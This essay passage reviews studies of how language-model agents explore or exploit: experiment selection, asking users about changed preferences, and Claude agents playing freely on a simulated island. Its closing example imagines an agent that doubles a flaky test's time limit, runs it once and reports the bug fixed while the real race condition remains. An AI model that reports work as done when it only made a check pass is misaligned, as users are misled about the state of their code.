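Akke and colleagues also write that instructions and changes to rewards can repair a faulty strategy or intention, but not a competence gap. They didn't train any models, so they have no evidence about the effects of changing rewards. Training is a common way to teach a missing skill, and in Ye and colleagues' household game, a small model that practised only exploring became much better at completing tasks. Here, a failure counts as a capability gap only if it persists when exploration is rewarded as well as requested, and nobody has tested that for these five models.

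### Whether the ability was there all along

When Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results, the models' preference for uncertain candidates rose to about the level of Thompson sampling. A critic could object that removing information doesn't give a model a new ability, so the models must already have been able to explore.

The objection is right about the general ability to explore, but wrong about the ability to explore with a long list of past experiments in the prompt. A model might have the first ability without the second, just as a person might be able to add up figures in a quiet room but not in a noisy office. Agents usually work with such a list, so lacking the second ability matters in practice. The objection does affect the remedy, because changing what the prompt contains may be enough.

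It is also unclear whose ability returned, since the models still had the statistical tool, which may have done much of the exploring.

A better test would take away the tool and replace the list with a summary of how often the model had tried each component and how well that component had performed. If the model then explored more, it already had the ability to explore but couldn't use it well with the list. If it didn't, the model probably lacked that ability and the tool had made up for it. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, the one prompt that succeeded with GPT-4 used a summary of this kind, among other changes.

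It is also uncertain whether the models should have explored more. Removing the history tended to help more on tasks where UCB did better than a purely local search, with a correlation of 0.6. But with only seven tasks, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.25 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

The evidence best supports a limited capability gap, in which these models have trouble choosing informative experiments when past results fill the prompt and there are too many options to list. It doesn't show a general inability to explore, and the ligand example suggests that preferences also contribute.

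### What tasks leave out

Poor specification is unlikely to explain those chemistry and biology results. The prompts included the current round, the total budget and the number of experiments left, and the stated goal was the best result by the end of the search. The scoring also rewarded finding good candidates early, so the prompts gave the models, if anything, more reason to explore than the scoring did.

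Everyday requests contain much less information. "Fix the login page" leaves out how many attempts the agent has, what resources each attempt uses and whether the agent can undo a mistake. Any of these can change the right choice, as in the two-machine game when the player plans to try the new machine once and then keep whichever looks better.

- **Attempts left.** The plan loses about 0.07 on average with two plays left and gains 0.20 with ten. A player who doesn't know which game this is should follow the plan only if there is at least a one-in-four chance of having ten plays.
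- **Cost of a trial.** With ten plays left, a fee of more than 0.20 for trying the new machine wipes out the gain.
- **Mistakes that can't be undone.** So does a 4 per cent chance that the trial breaks both machines for good, because the player would lose about 5.7 points of future winnings.

An observer who doesn't know what the agent believed about these three things can't tell whether it stopped exploring too early. Stating them is also the easiest remedy to test. In the potion game, this would mean telling players whether to fill flasks or learn recipes.

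Better instructions won't always prevent premature exploitation. The agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* knew how many questions there were and still settled early on one peer.

### Guessing instead of asking

A conversational assistant can explore by asking the user a question. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food. She later mentions trying local bakeries, which makes her preference uncertain, and then reveals that she now likes sweet things. An assistant that recommends savoury food throughout is exploiting old information.

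The researchers first asked people which replies they preferred, with three annotators judging each of 500 dialogues. They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 25,006 conversational turns in five languages. Language models wrote the conversations and judged the replies, classifying each by its main strategy: acting on the old preference, asking for information, checking whether the preference still held, hedging between options, or switching to the new preference.

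| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply that acted on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it | Acceptable strategy when writing a reply | Acceptable strategy when choosing among four replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 47.9% | 83.5% |

When the preference was uncertain, three of the five strategies were acceptable, so an assistant that picked one at random would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The models were right only 36.9 per cent of the time, evidently because they leaned heavily towards acting on what they remembered.

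The models did much better when they only had to recognise a suitable reply, scoring 82.4 per cent against 36.9. The 45-point difference exaggerates the gap, however, because two of the four replies on offer were acceptable and guessing alone would score 50 per cent. A model would score 82.4 per cent if it knew the answer in about 65 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest, and 65 per cent is still far above 36.9.

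The models could also carry out each strategy. When told which one to use, they used it on 95 per cent of turns. General guidance worked poorly, whether it was rules for when to use each strategy, worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Worked examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The models tended to become more cautious everywhere, including where people wanted a direct answer.

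The models will ask a question when told to ask one now, but they are bad at deciding for themselves when a question is needed. These results fit neither a simple default tendency nor a complete inability. A user can't easily fix the problem with instructions, because someone who knew exactly when the assistant should ask could just supply the missing information.

In four smaller open models, the researchers could tell from internal activity whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. Changing that part of the activity had no significant effect on the models' strategies, which suggests that the models didn't use this information when choosing how to reply.

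Dey and colleagues then trained the four models with GRPO. The ordinary reward, r_base, combined acceptable strategy, quality and user acceptability. A second version added a penalty:

r = r_base − 0.1 × KL(P ‖ Pref)

P is the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the five strategies, based on the model's activity as it begins its reply. Pref is the share of people who preferred each strategy in that situation, and KL measures how far P is from Pref. The ordinary reward raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent, and the penalty raised it to 65.5 per cent. The models could therefore learn at least part of the missing skill.

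The exploitation figures somewhat overstate the problem because many replies combined strategies and the researchers counted only the main one. A reply that recommended a savoury dish and then asked whether the user still preferred savoury food could count as exploitation, even though it also asked the right question.

### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos and colleagues gave their agents no task. They placed each of 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours and could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. Every hour the island reset and the agent began a new session, keeping only its own files of notes. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue.

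The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns and ran experiments. Nearly all discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. Six found that throwing an object mid-jump sends it much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

Each agent then had one hour for each of four set tasks. The researchers compared these agents with 13 others that had the same model and software but no notes from the island.

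| Task | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

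The model's weights didn't change, so any advantage had to come from the notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's notes, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks did not change significantly.

Notes could also preserve an early mistake. One agent recorded that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false note significantly improved its tallest tower. Another agent never recorded how to get onto raised ground. It spent 25 sessions in a row making pictures with the cubes, and it never reached a platform during its 30 hours or the later tests. The agent had no goal, so making pictures wasn't a wrong choice, but it learned less that was useful for the later tasks.

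A fresh agent came close to stopping too early on the tower task. It built two towers, which use ten of the twelve cubes, and reported that it had reached the maximum. It then kept exploring, picked up the rock, and noticed an extra cube after putting it down. After a few throws, it had enough cubes for three more towers. Its earlier conclusion had been reasonable given what it knew, but it had not yet learned that it could get more cubes.

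These results are strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 has no general inability to explore. They don't show that time without a goal is the best preparation, because no group spent 30 hours practising set tasks for comparison.

It is less clear whether the agents explored by default, because their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist quoted in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), cautions that the models may be "just trying to abide by the prompt". Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description and saw no clear difference in the range of their activities. But these agents still had files for recording what they learned and prompts to continue, both of which encourage activity.

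Other models explored much less under the same instructions. Of five agents running on GPT-5.5, only one reported building a tower, and the group spent more of its time resting or tidying files. Five agents running on Kimi K2.6 also did a narrow range of activities. Each model ran in its own developer's coding software, which may explain some of the difference.

### The case for exploring little by default

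Exploration takes time and money, and users may not want to spend either on it. In the personalisation study, people favoured direct action in 90.4 per cent of their choices when a preference was settled. An assistant that checks every preference would annoy users for little benefit.

Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one. A question is worth asking if the guess has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, assuming that the answer would prevent the mistake. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time should simply act.

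Exploring by trial can also do damage. One island agent threw the ring harder and harder to see how far it would go, and lost it in the ocean until the next reset. The fresh agent that discovered extra cubes knocked over one of its finished towers while throwing the rock. These agents lost only a few minutes on an island that resets every hour, but a company's database may have no such reset. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that roads and factories are no place for cars and robots to improvise.

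An unlikely error can still cause a very large loss, so a low default suits some actions better than others. Reading a file or searching a website rarely does harm. An agent should ask before deleting records to see what depends on them, even if it is fairly confident, because the damage can be permanent.

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes agents that work "with minimum human input". For example, an agent asked to help plan a wedding might research venues and vendors and compare prices on its own before drawing up budgets. This takes a good deal of exploration, all of it information gathering that requires no questions to the user. If a developer wants agents to work this way, asking few questions is partly an intended default.

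Published guidance is evidence only of what a developer intends. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### An agent repairing software

Suppose an online shop's automated checkout test fails in one run out of five. An agent sees that the error is a timeout, doubles the time limit, runs the test once and reports that it has fixed the bug. The real cause is that two processes sometimes change the same order at once.

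The agent stopped too soon if the user wanted a lasting repair. Without any repair, the test would pass a single run 80 per cent of the time, but it would pass 20 runs in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. A few more minutes of testing would therefore probably have exposed the mistake.

The user's request may have been the problem. The user wrote "Make this test pass" without mentioning that customers are being charged twice, that the agent can run the test 50 times, or that it is working on a disposable copy of the code. The team can add these facts and run the agent on the same bug several more times, since its behaviour will vary between runs. If the agent now looks for other causes, the remedy is to describe the task better.

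If the extra facts make no difference, the team can tell the agent to name three possible causes and run a test that could rule out each one before it edits anything. If the agent then finds the conflict between the two processes, it had the ability but didn't use it by default, and a standing instruction to work this way on intermittent faults should help. The instruction shouldn't cover spelling mistakes, where naming and testing three causes would waste time.

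The agent might instead list three causes and then test only different time limits. That would point to a capability gap, and given longer instructions, the agent would probably write longer plans and then make the same edits. A tool that records which processes changed each order would give the agent the evidence it failed to seek. Starting a new session without the earlier attempts might stop it from returning to the time limit. Its developer could also train it on bugs whose most obvious explanation is wrong.
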